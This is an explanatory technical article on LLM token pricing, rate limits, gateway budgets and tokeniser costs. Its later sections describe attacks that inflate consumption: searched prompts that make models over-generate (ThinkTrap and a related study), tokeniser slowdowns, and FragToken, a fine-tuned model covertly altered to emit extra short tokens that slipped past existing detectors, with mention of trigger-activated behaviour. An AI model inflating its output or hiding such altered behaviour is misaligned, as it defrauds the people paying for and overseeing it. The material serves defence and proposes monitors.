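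The maximum output is a setting, usually named max_tokens, that the application sends with each request. The model stops writing when it reaches that number of tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 3,000 input tokens and a maximum output of 32,000 tokens can cost up to 81.5 cents, 80 of them for output. Lowering the maximum to 1,250 tokens reduces the most it can cost to 4.6 cents. A limit of 60 requests a minute would allow spending of up to $48.90 a minute with the higher maximum and $2.78 with the lower one.

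The formula covers one call to the model. An agent that calls the model twenty times to finish a task needs twenty such calculations, and the input usually grows from call to call because each one includes the conversation so far. The true cost is often lower, since part of the input may come from the provider's cache at a reduced price. (Writing to the cache can cost more than ordinary input, and then the higher price belongs in the formula.)

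### The token bucket

Anthropic's *Rate limits* names the token bucket as the method behind the company's limits, and many other services use it too. Each user or organisation has an allowance that refills at a steady rate:

balance = min(C, previous balance + r × t)

Here C is the capacity of the bucket, r is the refill rate and t is the time since the last update. A request that draws n goes through if n is no larger than the balance, and the balance then falls by n. In a limit on requests, n is always 1. In a limit on tokens, n is the request's token count, which nobody knows exactly until the model has finished its answer. (The method comes from computer networking, where the "tokens" were permits to send data.)

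Traefik's *Token Rate Limit & Quota* gives an example with a limit of 1,000 tokens an hour, which refills at about 16.7 tokens a minute. Traefik makes a gateway, a program that sits between applications and model providers and passes requests along. A user who draws 600 tokens from a full bucket at 10:05 has 400 left, about 417 a minute later and about 483 at 10:10. (Traefik's own example arrives at 500 by counting one of the minutes twice.)

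A bucket can exceed its nominal rate because it admits up to C + r × T tokens over a period T. This user could therefore spend 1,000 tokens at once and another 1,000 as they arrive over the next hour. Traefik also offers a sliding window, which records when the user spent each token and returns it exactly an hour later. The window limits the user to 1,000 tokens in any hour, but a user who spends them all at 10:00 gets no more until 11:00. Traefik recommends the bucket for uneven traffic and the window for budgets.

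Budgets that reset at a fixed time can let a customer use two periods' allowance in quick succession. The daily budget in Fairvisor's *LLM Token Limiter*, another tool that checks requests on their way to a model, resets at midnight UTC. One of its example configurations allows 60,000 tokens a minute and 1.2 million a day. A customer who sends at the full rate from 23:40 to 00:20 uses two days' allowance in 40 minutes.

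Providers may also enforce a rate limit over a shorter interval than the one stated. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a burst of ten requests can fail even if the user has sent nothing else that minute.

### What the providers count

Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. In the lowest of its three standard tiers, Claude Opus 5.5 has limits of 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. An application can use all 4,000 requests only if they average no more than 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. If each request has 10,000 input tokens, the application reaches the input limit after 200 requests.

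Other providers count differently. OpenAI limits requests and tokens by the minute and by the day, while Google, as of July 2026, usually limits requests and input tokens. Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for calling many companies' models, has separate rules for each of its two entry points. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* covers bedrock-runtime, and its *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* covers bedrock-mantle.

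| Service | Main limits | Cached input | Requested maximum output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute | reads are free, writes count | doesn't count |
| OpenAI | requests and tokens, per minute and per day | no exemption in its rate-limit guide | counts if it exceeds the estimate for the request |
| Google | requests per minute and per day, input tokens per minute | no exemption in its rate-limit guide | no role in its three main limits |
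| AWS, bedrock-runtime | input and output tokens together, per minute and per day | reads are free, writes count | reserved at the start, then corrected |
| AWS, bedrock-mantle | input tokens and output tokens per minute | reads are free | reserved from the input limit, then corrected |

The last column matters most in practice, because the same maximum output setting affects the limits differently on each service. Anthropic counts only the tokens that the model writes, so a high maximum uses up none of the rate limit, though it still raises the worst-case cost. On Bedrock, a high maximum can block requests from an application that hardly uses its quota. AWS gives the example of a request to Claude Sonnet with 1,000 input tokens and no maximum set. Bedrock reserves 65,000 tokens of the quota, which covers the input and the model's full capacity of 64,000 output tokens, even though the answer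 is only 100 tokens long.

OpenAI's rule is less clear. According to its guide, a request counts as either its maximum output or an estimate of its tokens based on character count, whichever is larger. In an older forum thread, *Client-side rate limiting*, a user compared the balances OpenAI returned with his own logs and concluded that the system adds the two numbers. A 4,000-character prompt with a maximum output of 1,000 tokens would count as 1,000 tokens under the published rule and about 2,000 under his. OpenAI may have changed the calculation since. Developers can check by sending a few requests of known size and seeing how far the remaining balance drops.

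Bedrock also gives output tokens more weight than input tokens when it counts them against the quota. Each output token uses five tokens of quota for Anthropic's models up to version 4.7, fifteen for version 4.8 and ten for several newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5. Bedrock still bills for the actual number of tokens. At a weight of five, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens uses 1,500 tokens of quota but is billed as 1,100.

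Some services have dropped request limits. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*, the bedrock-mantle endpoint has none, and neither do Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on the bedrock-runtime endpoint.

The token limits in Anthropic's lowest standard tier are too high to do much to control a bill. In that tier, Claude Opus 4.7 and its neighbouring versions share an allowance of 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. Using all of it costs $20 a minute at list prices ($10 for input and $10 for output). Cached reads are billed too, but they don't count towards the input limit. In Anthropic's example, where 80% of the input comes from the cache, the application reads another 8 million cached tokens a minute, which adds $4 at $0.50 per million.

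Providers therefore also limit spending. Anthropic's lowest standard tier has a cap of $500 a month, which someone with a stolen key could exhaust in 25 minutes at $20 a minute. Google limits spending over a rolling ten minutes for some accounts, with a limit of $10 in its first paid tier. A monthly cap limits the loss, but once an organisation reaches Anthropic's cap, its requests fail until the first day of the next month unless it gets a higher limit sooner. If an application doesn't limit how much each user can spend, a single user can take it offline for weeks.

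A sudden increase in usage can also trigger a refusal. Anthropic compares each minute's usage with the organisation's recent peak and allows only a limited increase above it. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. It also counts failed requests toward the limit, so retrying immediately uses up more of it. Anthropic returns the same status code, 429, for an exhausted monthly cap as for an ordinary rate limit, but for the cap it gives no waiting time. Software that retries every 429 will therefore keep failing until the month ends.

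### Getting a token count

The estimate that takes the least computation is the number of characters divided by four, which Fairvisor uses by default, rounding up. It can be far off, as CLEAR's test sentence shows. The English version has about 69 characters, which gives an estimate of 17 tokens, but the actual count is 13. The Amharic version has about 46 characters, which gives an estimate of 12 tokens, but the actual count is 78. The estimate is almost a third too high for English and 6.5 times too low for Amharic. It also wrongly gives the Amharic sentence fewer tokens than the English one.

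Traefik estimates tokens by dividing the length of the whole request body by four. If it measures that length in bytes, as is usual for request bodies, the Amharic sentence comes to at most 138 bytes, or about 34 tokens, which is closer but still less than half the real number. The estimate can also depend on the client's software, because some JSON libraries write each non-English character as a six-character code, which would raise it to as much as 69. Images cause a larger error in the other direction. A million-byte image becomes about 1.33 million characters in Base64, which Traefik's rule counts as 333,000 tokens, while the largest image in Willison's test took 4,744.

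Estimates can also miss parts of the request. In an example from Anthropic's *Token counting*, a user asks "What's the weather like in San Francisco?" and the application offers the model a weather tool. The question has 41 characters, or about 10 tokens by the rule of four, but the whole request has 403 tokens, mostly because of the tool's description and the text that goes with it. Fairvisor's estimator uses the content of the messages when it finds any, so it would probably leave out a tool description elsewhere in the request.

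Fairvisor can instead accept a token estimate in a request header. This works if a trusted component has counted the tokens. If users can set the header, they can choose how much each request counts against their quota.

Running the model's own tokeniser gives a much better count. Developers can do this on their own machines if the vocabulary is public, though they still have to add the reserved tokens and any other text that the provider inserts. Anthropic runs a counting endpoint for its closed models, which takes the same input as a real request and returns the number of input tokens. It is free and has a separate limit of 5,000 requests a minute in the lowest standard tier. The endpoint doesn't support most of Anthropic's server-side tools, such as web search, because their results become part of the input only while the model is working. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Token counting*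 called the result an estimate that may differ slightly from actual use.

The provider's response contains the final token count, in a field usually named "usage". This is the right number for accounting, but it arrives after the model has done the work. With streaming, where the user sees the answer as the model writes it, the count comes only at the end. Traefik therefore holds back a streamed answer until it is complete and sends it in one piece, so the user loses the benefit of streaming.

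Providers differ on whether the input count in the usage field includes cached tokens. *Rate limiting for LLMs*, the guide to the open gateway agentgateway, explains that Anthropic and Bedrock leave them out, so the gateway adds them back before counting usage against a budget. When Traefik can't find the count in the configured location, it records zero tokens and lets the traffic continue. A small change in a provider's response format could therefore switch off a token limit without producing an error.

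The character estimate is still useful because it needs no network call and can reject an obviously oversized request in microseconds. But a limit that depends on it needs a correction afterwards, whether the estimate was too high or too low.

### Counting afterwards or reserving first

The simplest token budget checks whether anything is left, lets the request through and subtracts its tokens when the response arrives. In agentgateway's example, the budget is 100 tokens a minute and each request uses 39, so three requests succeed, using 117 tokens in total, and the fourth fails. Envoy AI Gateway's *Usage-based Rate Limiting* recommends the same arrangement, subtracting nothing when the request arrives and the full amount when the response does. An operator who suspends a customer by setting the limit to zero will therefore still let one more request through.

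If requests arrive one at a time, a user can exceed the budget by no more than the last request. With simultaneous requests, the excess can be much larger. Suppose a user with a budget of 100,000 tokens a minute sends 50 requests of 8,000 tokens at the same moment. The system checks each one against the full budget, because none of the others has finished, and accepts all 50. Together they use 400,000 tokens, four times the limit.

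The long-run effect of such a burst depends on whether the system carries the excess into the next minute. agentgateway restores the budget when the minute is over, so the user could repeat the burst every minute and sustain four times the intended rate. Traefik allows negative balances, so a bucket at −300,000 that refills at 100,000 a minute takes three minutes to get back to zero, which brings the long-run average much closer to the limit.

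Reserving tokens in advance prevents the overshoot. Fairvisor's limiter works like this:

1. It estimates the number of tokens in the prompt.
2. It adds the request's maximum output, or a default of 1,000 tokens if the request has none.
3. It rejects the request if the prompt or the total exceeds a cap for single requests.
4. It draws the total from the minute's bucket and then from the daily budget, and rejects the request if either is too low.
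5. After the response, it compares the reservation with actual use and refunds the difference.

If each request reserves 8,000 tokens, a budget of 100,000 tokens has room for 12 of the 50 simultaneous requests, and the other 38 are rejected. The 12 requests reserve 96,000 tokens, and the remaining 4,000 are too few for another.

Reserving tokens can delay requests unnecessarily when they use less than they reserve. If each of those 50 requests reserved 8,000 tokens but used only 2,000, their combined use would exactly match the budget, but the limiter would admit only 12 at first. The other 38 would wait until unused tokens were returned. Setting the maximum output close to the expected length reduces this problem, which is why AWS recommends it.

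A reservation also protects the budget only if it is at least as large as the final charge, and on bedrock-runtime it can be much smaller. In AWS's example, a request has 4,000 countable input tokens, a maximum output of 1,250 and an actual output of 1,000. Bedrock reserves 5,250 tokens but later charges 9,000 against the quota, because it applies the weight of five only to output the model has written. A quota of 100,000 would admit 19 such requests at once, which would use 171,000 tokens. If the maximum output were 32,000, Bedrock would reserve 36,000 tokens per request and admit only two, which would use 18,000.

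Fairvisor's reservation can also be too small because its default of 1,000 output tokens doesn't stop a model from writing 20,000, so the application should always send its own maximum. (OpenAI's help pages currently call this setting max_completion_tokens or max_output_tokens, depending on the interface.) The prompt estimate can also be too low, as it was for Amharic. For an Amharic document of 46,000 characters with the same ratio of characters to tokens as CLEAR's sentence, Fairvisor estimates 11,500 tokens, which is within the cap of 12,000 in its example configuration. The document actually contains 78,000 tokens, more than the customer's entire allowance for a minute.

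The refund step may not correct this undercount. If the limiter reserved 800 tokens for the answer and the answer has 500, the total reservation was 12,300 tokens and actual use was 78,500. Fairvisor's guide describes returning tokens when the reservation was too large, but not deducting more when it was too small, so the other 66,200 tokens would go uncounted. A limiter with the correct tokeniser avoids most of the problem. Databricks, a data platform, takes this approach. Microsoft explains that the platform counts the actual prompt when the request arrives and reserves output tokens based on max_tokens.

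Another option is to stop the model partway through an answer. The bedrock-mantle endpoint reserves tokens at the start, counts output as the model generates it, and ends the answer when the output quota runs out. Fairvisor can also cut off streamed answers, but agentgateway cannot. Cutting an answer off keeps usage within the budget, but the user gets an incomplete answer and the customer still pays for it.

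Each of these methods needs a counter that all copies of the gateway share. agentgateway's local limits run separately in each copy, so four copies with a limit of 100,000 tokens each can let through 400,000, even when requests arrive one at a time. Its global limits avoid this by using an external service. Operators also have to decide what happens when the counter fails. Fairvisor lets traffic through if it can't update its counters, which keeps the application running but leaves the budget unprotected until someone notices the failure in the logs.

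### Length caps and the context window

Most web forms already cap the length of a message in characters, and such a cap is easier to enforce than a token budget. However, the number of tokens that fits under the cap varies widely. In kb.iter.ca (2026), a set of personal notes on Claude's newer tokeniser, a message of 80,000 x's came to 80,011 tokens. The rule of four characters per token predicts 20,000, which is about right for the older tokeniser because it grouped the x's in fours.

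| 8,000 characters of | Tokens |
|---|---|
| English at four characters per token | 2,000 |
| The letter x, Claude's newer tokeniser | about 8,000 |
| Amharic, at the rate of CLEAR's sentence | about 13,600 |
| Four-byte characters with no merges | 32,000 |

The last row is the maximum for a byte-level tokeniser, one token per byte. A cap in bytes is therefore safer than one in characters. If the limit is 8,000 bytes, no message can exceed 8,000 tokens, apart from reserved tokens and any text that normalisation adds. The disadvantage is that an Amharic writer gets only about 2,700 characters, compared with 8,000 for an English writer. A reasonable compromise is to check a generous byte cap first, to keep huge inputs away from the tokeniser, and then a token cap to control cost.

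Even "character" has several meanings in software. A simple emoji has a length of two in JavaScript, one in Python and four in a system that counts UTF-8 bytes. The same message can therefore be within a length cap when checked in the browser and over it when checked on the server.

The context window is a length cap that the application can't change. It has to hold the standing instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and usually the answer as well. An application that estimates length from characters may overfill it. Suppose a window of 100,000 tokens has 80,000 left for the conversation, and each message is as long as ten of CLEAR's sentences. That space holds 615 such messages in English and 102 in Amharic. The rule of four counts each Amharic message as 115 tokens instead of 780, so the application would allow 695 of them. They would take about 542,000 tokens, nearly seven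 times the available space.

Some services reject a request that is too long. In other cases, the application or a library it uses cuts the text to fit. Cutting from the end removes the user's latest question. Cutting from the beginning removes the oldest messages, and can also remove the developer's standing instructions if they are part of the same text. A user who sends enough long messages could then push out those instructions unintentionally. If the input fits but leaves too little room for the answer, the answer stops mid-sentence.

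Applications can prevent most of this by reserving space for the instructions and the answer before adding anything else. They can then count tokens as the model does and add whole messages, newest first, until the next one doesn't fit. Adding whole messages is better than cutting the text at the last available token, which can split a character whose bytes span two tokens.

### Limits set for an older tokeniser

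Changing the tokeniser affects limits as well as bills. Anthropic says Claude's newer tokeniser produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text. If a developer switches to a model that uses it and keeps the same settings, a token limit will allow less text and a character limit will allow more tokens.

A budget of 100,000 tokens a minute now holds about 23% less text than before. An answer that used to take 900 tokens fitted within a maximum output of 1,000, but the same answer now takes about 1,170 and is cut off. At the rates Playcode measured, a cap of 16,000 characters used to let in about 3,600 tokens of English prose and now lets in about 4,800. A developer who chose that cap to keep messages under 4,000 tokens would now let in some that exceed it.

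Anthropic advises developers to count the tokens in the same request with the old model and the new one and compare the results. This comparison is worth making with typical requests in each language the application supports, because the token count for Playcode's Chinese sample hardly changed. Raising every limit by 30% would give users writing in Chinese an increase they don't need.

### Tokens or characters as the unit of a quota

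An application that gives every user the same number of tokens gives some of them much less service. With a daily quota of 7,800 tokens, a user could send CLEAR's sentence 600 times in English but only 100 times in Amharic. With a quota of 6,900 characters, they could send it 100 times in English or 150 times in Amharic. The character quota treats the two languages much more equally, but using it up takes 1,300 tokens in English and 11,700 in Amharic, nine times as many.

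The developer pays for that difference, and deliberate misuse could make it larger. At four tokens per character, 6,900 characters could take up to 27,600 tokens, sixteen times what the rule of four characters per token predicts. That is still a firm maximum, and it costs about 14 cents at $5 per million input tokens. A character quota does not limit the tokens used by images.

An application can adjust the token quota for each language, but it must then detect the language reliably and deal with messages that mix several. If users can choose the language in their settings, someone who selects Amharic and writes in English gets six times the normal allowance.

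Two limits together work better. The application can give every user the same number of messages, with a length cap that suits all supported languages, and add a token ceiling high enough for the language that needs the most tokens. To allow 100 of CLEAR's sentences a day, the ceiling has to be 7,800 tokens, though an English user reaches the message limit after 1,300. At $5 per million input tokens, one account's input can then cost up to 3.9 cents a day, compared with 0.65 cents under a 1,300-token ceiling. The developer accepts this higher maximum in exchange for equal service, but the average bill won't rise in proportion because most accounts won't come near the ceiling.

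The ceiling should also reflect the prices of different kinds of token. Envoy AI Gateway lets operators write their own formula, and its example counts each cached input token as 0.1 ordinary input tokens and each output token as 1.5. Opus 4.7's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, so the output weight would need to be 5. With a weight of 1.5 and the same quota, a user who asks for long answers could spend more than three times as much money as one who sends long prompts.

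Developers currently have to measure differences between languages themselves. The investor quoted by IT之家 thinks completely equal treatment of all languages may be unrealistic, but wants the major AI companies to publish what equally difficult tasks cost in each language and commit to measurable improvements for the languages they serve worst.

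## How requests and altered models raise token consumption

The limits described so far assume that users want answers. Some users instead want to make an application do as much computation as possible, to run up its owner's bill or slow it down for everyone else. They can do this by increasing the time the tokeniser takes, the number of input tokens or the number of output tokens.

| What increases | What it uses up | Who pays |
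|---|---|---|
| Tokenising time | ordinary processor time, before the model starts | whoever runs the tokeniser, often the application itself |
| Input tokens | one pass through the model for the whole prompt | the application's owner through the bill, or the model's host in computing time |
| Output and reasoning tokens | one pass through the model for every token, plus memory until the answer ends | the same people, usually at a higher price per token, and other users who have to wait |

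Attackers who call a provider's interface from their own accounts pay for their own tokens. If they use a free chatbot, its owner pays, and if they use a stolen key, the key's owner pays.

The security community calls this risk unbounded consumption. It is one of ten categories in a list for language-model applications that OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation for software security, updated in August. In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers any application that lets users run a model excessively and without control. This includes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to cause unsustainable costs.

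The new edition moves the category from tenth place to sixth. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the emphasis has shifted from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing and the victim spends a lot. The entry recommends cost controls that count tokens, spending caps and circuit breakers that stop runaway agents, and Invicti concludes that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough. The higher rank mostly reflects opinion, since a vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of the score and a set of 7,714 recorded incidents makes up the rest.

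### Time spent tokenising

A simple BPE program checks every pair of neighbouring pieces, makes the join that comes earliest in the learned order, and starts again from the first pair. For *lowest*, the toy tokeniser would check five pairs, then four, three, two and one, which is 15 checks. A chunk of n letters needs up to n(n − 1)/2 checks, so doubling its length roughly quadruples this maximum. A chunk of 1,000 letters can take about 500,000 checks, and one of 100,000 letters about five billion.

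Ordinary text stays far below these numbers because the tokeniser first cuts it into short chunks. For example, 100,000 letters in five-letter words make 20,000 chunks, which need at most ten checks each, or 200,000 in total. Processing time becomes excessive only if the first cut leaves a very long stretch of text whole. In tiktoken, OpenAI's tokeniser library, a single 20,000-character word could take several seconds to tokenise.

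In *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models* (November 2024), Willison passed on a warning from the developer Tom MacWright that a 100,000-character string could take down a service that passes user text straight to tiktoken. The public report of the problem had been open for more than a year, so Willison advised truncating text to a character limit before counting its tokens.

The usual fix is to store the possible joins in a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to the next one to make. The program makes the same joins but doesn't have to search all the pairs again after each one. For a chunk of 100,000 letters, this takes a few million steps instead of five billion checks. Heaps take longer to set up, so one proposed patch for tiktoken used them only for chunks of more than 500 characters.

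A library's speed on normal text is a poor guide to its worst case. In GitHub's *So many tokens, so little time*, the company's own tokeniser was almost four times as fast as tiktoken on a normal benchmark and about ten times as fast as Hugging Face's. Although tiktoken beat Hugging Face's library on that benchmark, it is slower on a long enough chunk, because its time grew with the square of the length while Hugging Face's library used a heap. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* describes an algorithm whose running time grows at most in proportion to n log² t, where n is the length of the input and t is the length of the longest token. The vocabulary fixes t in advance, so a text twice as long takes at most about twice the time.

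The first cut can also be slow. Many tokenisers make it with a regular expression, and some programs that run regular expressions backtrack, which means that when a match fails partway, they give up some of the characters they have matched and try again. If the pattern can divide the same text in many ways, the program may try a huge number of them. *Add possessive quantifiers to avoid catastrophic backtracking* (l0rinc, 2024) fixed a crash in tiktoken by rewriting the pattern so that the program never gives back what it has matched, which also made normal encoding faster. The developer proposed the change in February 2024 and the project accepted it in October, so applications on older releases may still have the slow pattern.

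A fix for js-tiktoken, a JavaScript version of the library, has taken longer. mikolalysenko (2024) proposed one in April 2024, in *Replace js-tiktoken BPE merge algorithm with faster heap based algorithm*, and it was still awaiting acceptance in June 2026. mikolalysenko thought the flaw deserved "a mild CVE", an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because attackers could use it against services that check user input. Many of these services count tokens before sending anything to a model. A JavaScript server usually runs its application code on a single thread, so one slow count can delay every other user.

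### Input that grows by itself

Sending long prompts is the crudest way to raise a bill, and length caps already limit what a user can enter. The caps may not limit the results of an agent's tools, which are added to the conversation that the agent resends at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, twenty steps use 420,000 input tokens in total and forty steps use 1.64 million. At $5 per million tokens, doubling the steps from twenty to forty raises the cost nearly fourfold, from $2.10 to $8.20.

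An attacker therefore doesn't need to send a long input. A web page or tool result that keeps the agent working for another twenty steps has the same effect. Caching makes repeated tokens cheaper but doesn't slow the growth in token count.

### Answers that run on

Long answers cost more than long prompts because the model runs once for every token it writes. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, a 20-token prompt costs a hundredth of a cent and a 4,096-token answer costs just over ten cents, about a thousand times as much.

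*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an automated search can find short prompts that make models write at length, even if the attacker sees only the replies. The researchers tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and counted an answer of more than 4,096 tokens as a success. The search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents for an OpenAI model. Prompts found for one model rarely worked on unrelated ones, where most answers stayed under 800 tokens. An attacker would therefore usually have to repeat the search for each target.

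Their threshold of 4,096 tokens is low by current standards. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 99,072 tokens for the drawing task mentioned earlier, without any attack. An answer of 4,096 tokens may be much longer than the user needs, but it isn't evidence that the model can't stop.

The same researchers also attacked their own server, which is a better indication of the practical risk. They ran a model with eight billion parameters on four consumer graphics cards and sent it ten prompts a minute, a rate that many request limits would allow. Each prompt took about four minutes to process, so about forty answers were in progress before the first one finished. After about eighty prompts, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed.

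Li and colleagues then tried capping the length of each answer. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the server still slowed down with a cap of 256. Only a cap of 128 tokens kept it stable, which they consider too short for a usable service. They conclude that output caps are a poor defence, but this result may have more to do with the server's limited capacity. Ten 256-token answers a minute come to only about 43 tokens a second, so ten ordinary questions a minute would probably have slowed it down too. For an application billed by the token, caps work well because they limit what each answer can cost.

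Li and colleagues tested two other defences on a larger server with eight data-centre processors. One stopped any answer that repeated too many four-token sequences. It delayed the collapse by only a few dozen prompts, because the long answers repeated the same meaning in different words. The other gave each request a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, and then moved it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running but slowed down legitimate long answers. They expect this defence to struggle if several attackers send requests at once.

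Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, measured how often models fail to stop by themselves. They trained a small program to write text that encourages long answers, then ran each model 1,000 times with the program and 1,000 times without it, capping answers at 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Average answer in tokens, normal | Average answer, attacked | Reached the cap, normal | Reached the cap, attacked |
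|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 | 2,055 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These models are small and several years old. Manu and colleagues tested no model with 30 billion or more parameters or a context window of 32,000 or more tokens, so the percentages can't be applied to current commercial models. In the table, Phi-3-mini reached the output cap in 2.3% of the normal runs, so an application needs a cap even if nobody is attacking it.

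With a reasoning model, the cap has to count the tokens the model writes before its visible answer. Providers generally charge for them as output, and a cap on the length of the displayed text doesn't limit how many there are.

### A model altered to write shorter tokens

Token consumption can also rise without hostile requests if someone has altered the model. Wang and colleagues consider a company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job) and then runs the result on its own hardware. Using Wang and colleagues' method, FragToken, the contractor can deliver a model that writes readable answers in more, shorter tokens. The tokeniser stays the same. The contractor needs no further access because ordinary requests cause the extra work.

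The extra tokens come from noncanonical sequences, and the model has to run once for each token, however short it is. In one example, the canonical tokenisation of "She is as beautiful as a rainbow." has eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The altered model used 19 tokens for the same visible text, splitting *beautiful* into seven pieces.

The token inflation ratio measures this splitting:

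token inflation ratio = |z| ÷ |E(D(z))|

As before, z is the sequence of tokens, D is the decoder and E is the encoder, and the bars stand for the number of tokens. The ratio for the rainbow sentence is 19 ÷ 8, or about 2.4. In the toy vocabulary, writing *lowest* as [lo, w, est] instead of [low, est] gives a ratio of 1.5. A model that writes only canonical tokens has a ratio of 1.

Wang and colleagues altered four open models and tested them on school mathematics, everyday physical reasoning and science questions. The ratios in the table are averages over the three tests.

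| Model | Token inflation ratio | Average accuracy, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.46 | 81.9%, 80.4% | 84.5%, 78.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2.23 | 82.3%, 81.6% | 79.9%, 74.7% |
| Falcon3-7B | 2.09 | 83.6%, 82.1% | 88.7%, 83.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.99 | 68.7%, 75.4% | 81.7%, 78.7% |

A customer who checked only average accuracy would see little reason to complain. OLMo-2's average even rose, because it gained 20 points on the science questions. Mathematics scores fell by three to six points on all four models. A customer might notice that, but fine-tuning often makes a model slightly worse at something, so the drop wouldn't lead them to suspect the tokens.

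The effect on running costs is much larger. On 50 everyday instructions, the altered model generated 2.56 times as many tokens as the original and took 2.44 times as long, although its visible answers were 10.3% shorter. If generation time limits capacity, a company that needed 100 processors for the original model would need about 244 for the altered one.

Attacks that depend on special prompts have less effect when most users are honest. FragToken also slowed down honest requests, so when 10% of requests were hostile, it made average generation time 2.56 times as long, compared with 1.88 times for the strongest other attack in the study.

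Changing the model's settings did little to help. The ratio barely changed when Wang and colleagues varied the randomness of the model's choices or stored its weights at lower precision. A strong repetition penalty reduced the ratio to 1.55, but it also reduced accuracy to 52% for the altered model and 55% for the original.

Existing detectors also missed the change. At least one of five checks flagged 9 of the altered model's 50 answers (18%), compared with 11 of the original's 50 (22%). The researchers had set each check to flag only about one normal answer in twenty, so both figures look like ordinary false alarms.

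The checks tested for other things: two for strange wording in the prompt, one for repeated phrases in the answer, and two for signs of repetition in the model's internal activity. The last two also used a canonical version of the start of each answer, which no longer contained any unusual splitting.

### Comparing the count with a fresh one

Wang and colleagues used the token inflation ratio to measure their attack, but a company that runs its own model could use it as a monitor. The calculation has four steps:

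1. Count the tokens that the model generated, leaving out reserved tokens.
2. Decode them into text.
3. Encode that text with a trusted copy of the tokeniser and count again.
4. Divide the first count by the second.

The results suggest that this would work well. The unmodified models and those given ordinary fine-tuning had a ratio of 1.00 on every test. The lowest ratio for an altered model was 1.47, for OLMo-2 on mathematics. A threshold of 1.1 would have separated the altered models from the rest on every test. But Wang and colleagues did not try the ratio as a defence, so they don't report a detection rate or a rate of false alarms on individual answers.

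The monitor would be hard to evade because it measures the extra tokens directly. A contractor could keep the ratio below 1.1 by making the model split words less often, but the attack would then add less than 10% to the token count. Making the visible answers longer could add more tokens, but the extra text would be easy to see.

Unmodified models occasionally produce noncanonical tokens too, so some of their answers will have a ratio slightly above 1. In a four-token answer, one extra token raises the ratio to 1.25. It is therefore better to add up both counts over many answers and divide the totals.

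Totals also give a better estimate of the cost. For the 50 everyday instructions, the average of the individual ratios was 3.65. The original model wrote about 4.6 characters per token and the altered one about 1.6, which suggests a ratio of roughly 2.9 for all the text together. The average is higher because it gives a short answer the same weight as a long one.

Re-encoding an answer adds negligible work. In l0rinc's test, tiktoken encoded about 12 million bytes a second on one processor thread even before the fix. At that speed, an English answer of 1,350 characters takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

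The best time to run the comparison is before accepting a delivered model, using a few dozen ordinary prompts of different kinds. The comparison should continue after deployment, because a contractor could presumably train a model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase. The trusted copy of the tokeniser should come from the model's original publisher, not the contractor.

### Setting the limits

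The byte cap on messages has to be applied before the tokeniser runs, or attackers can target the size check. With a cap of 8,000 bytes, even the slow merge loop needs no more than 32 million pair checks, compared with about five billion for a chunk of 100,000 bytes. The cap should also apply to uploaded files and web pages, which can be split into smaller parts if necessary. Slow regular expressions are harder to bound this way, so it is safer to run the tokeniser in a separate process that the application can stop after a set time, because a timer on the same thread may never run.

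Output caps work best when they fit the task. An application that sorts messages into categories may need ten tokens per answer, while one that writes reports may need several thousand. If both share a cap, every sorting request could cost as much as a report. If many answers stop at the cap, the developer should find out why before raising it. At 1.6 characters per token, a 500-token cap allows only about 800 characters, compared with 2,300 at the normal rate, so complaints about unfinished answers could be the first sign of an altered model.

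Time limits catch problems that a token cap misses, such as a slow tool or an agent that makes many short calls. When time runs out, the application has to cancel the request to the model. If it only closes the user's connection, the model may continue to generate tokens and add to the bill.

Each user also needs a budget in tokens or money, ideally one that reserves the maximum output in advance. For an agent, the budget should cover the whole task, with a limit on the number of steps. A company that hosts its own model should limit how many requests each user can run at once, because unfinished answers take up memory. Attackers can open several accounts, so the application also needs an overall spending limit.

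An alert on tokens per visible character can detect increases that stay within these limits. In the test with 50 instructions, the original model used about 0.22 tokens per character and the altered one about 0.62. The normal ratio depends on the language, so each language needs its own baseline. If the provider reports reasoning tokens, the developer should count them separately, because longer reasoning also raises the ratio.

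A new tokeniser can set off the same alert. If the developer can see the generated tokens, they can identify the cause by re-encoding the answers with the model's current tokeniser and comparing the token counts. The ratio of generated to re-encoded tokens stays close to 1 if only the tokeniser has changed, but is higher if the model is splitting words unnecessarily.

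## Billing by a token count the customer cannot check

A company that runs its own model can see every token the model generates, but a customer of a hosted model usually gets only the text and a token count. The provider counts the tokens and sends the bill, and the customer has no independent record of the count.

The customer can't work out the token count from the text either, because a model can produce the same text from noncanonical tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects a provider's incentives. A summary of the paper gives the example of "Damascus", which can be one token or four (*Da*, *ma*, *s*, *cus*). A provider that generated one token and reported four would charge four times as much for the word, and the customer would see the same text.

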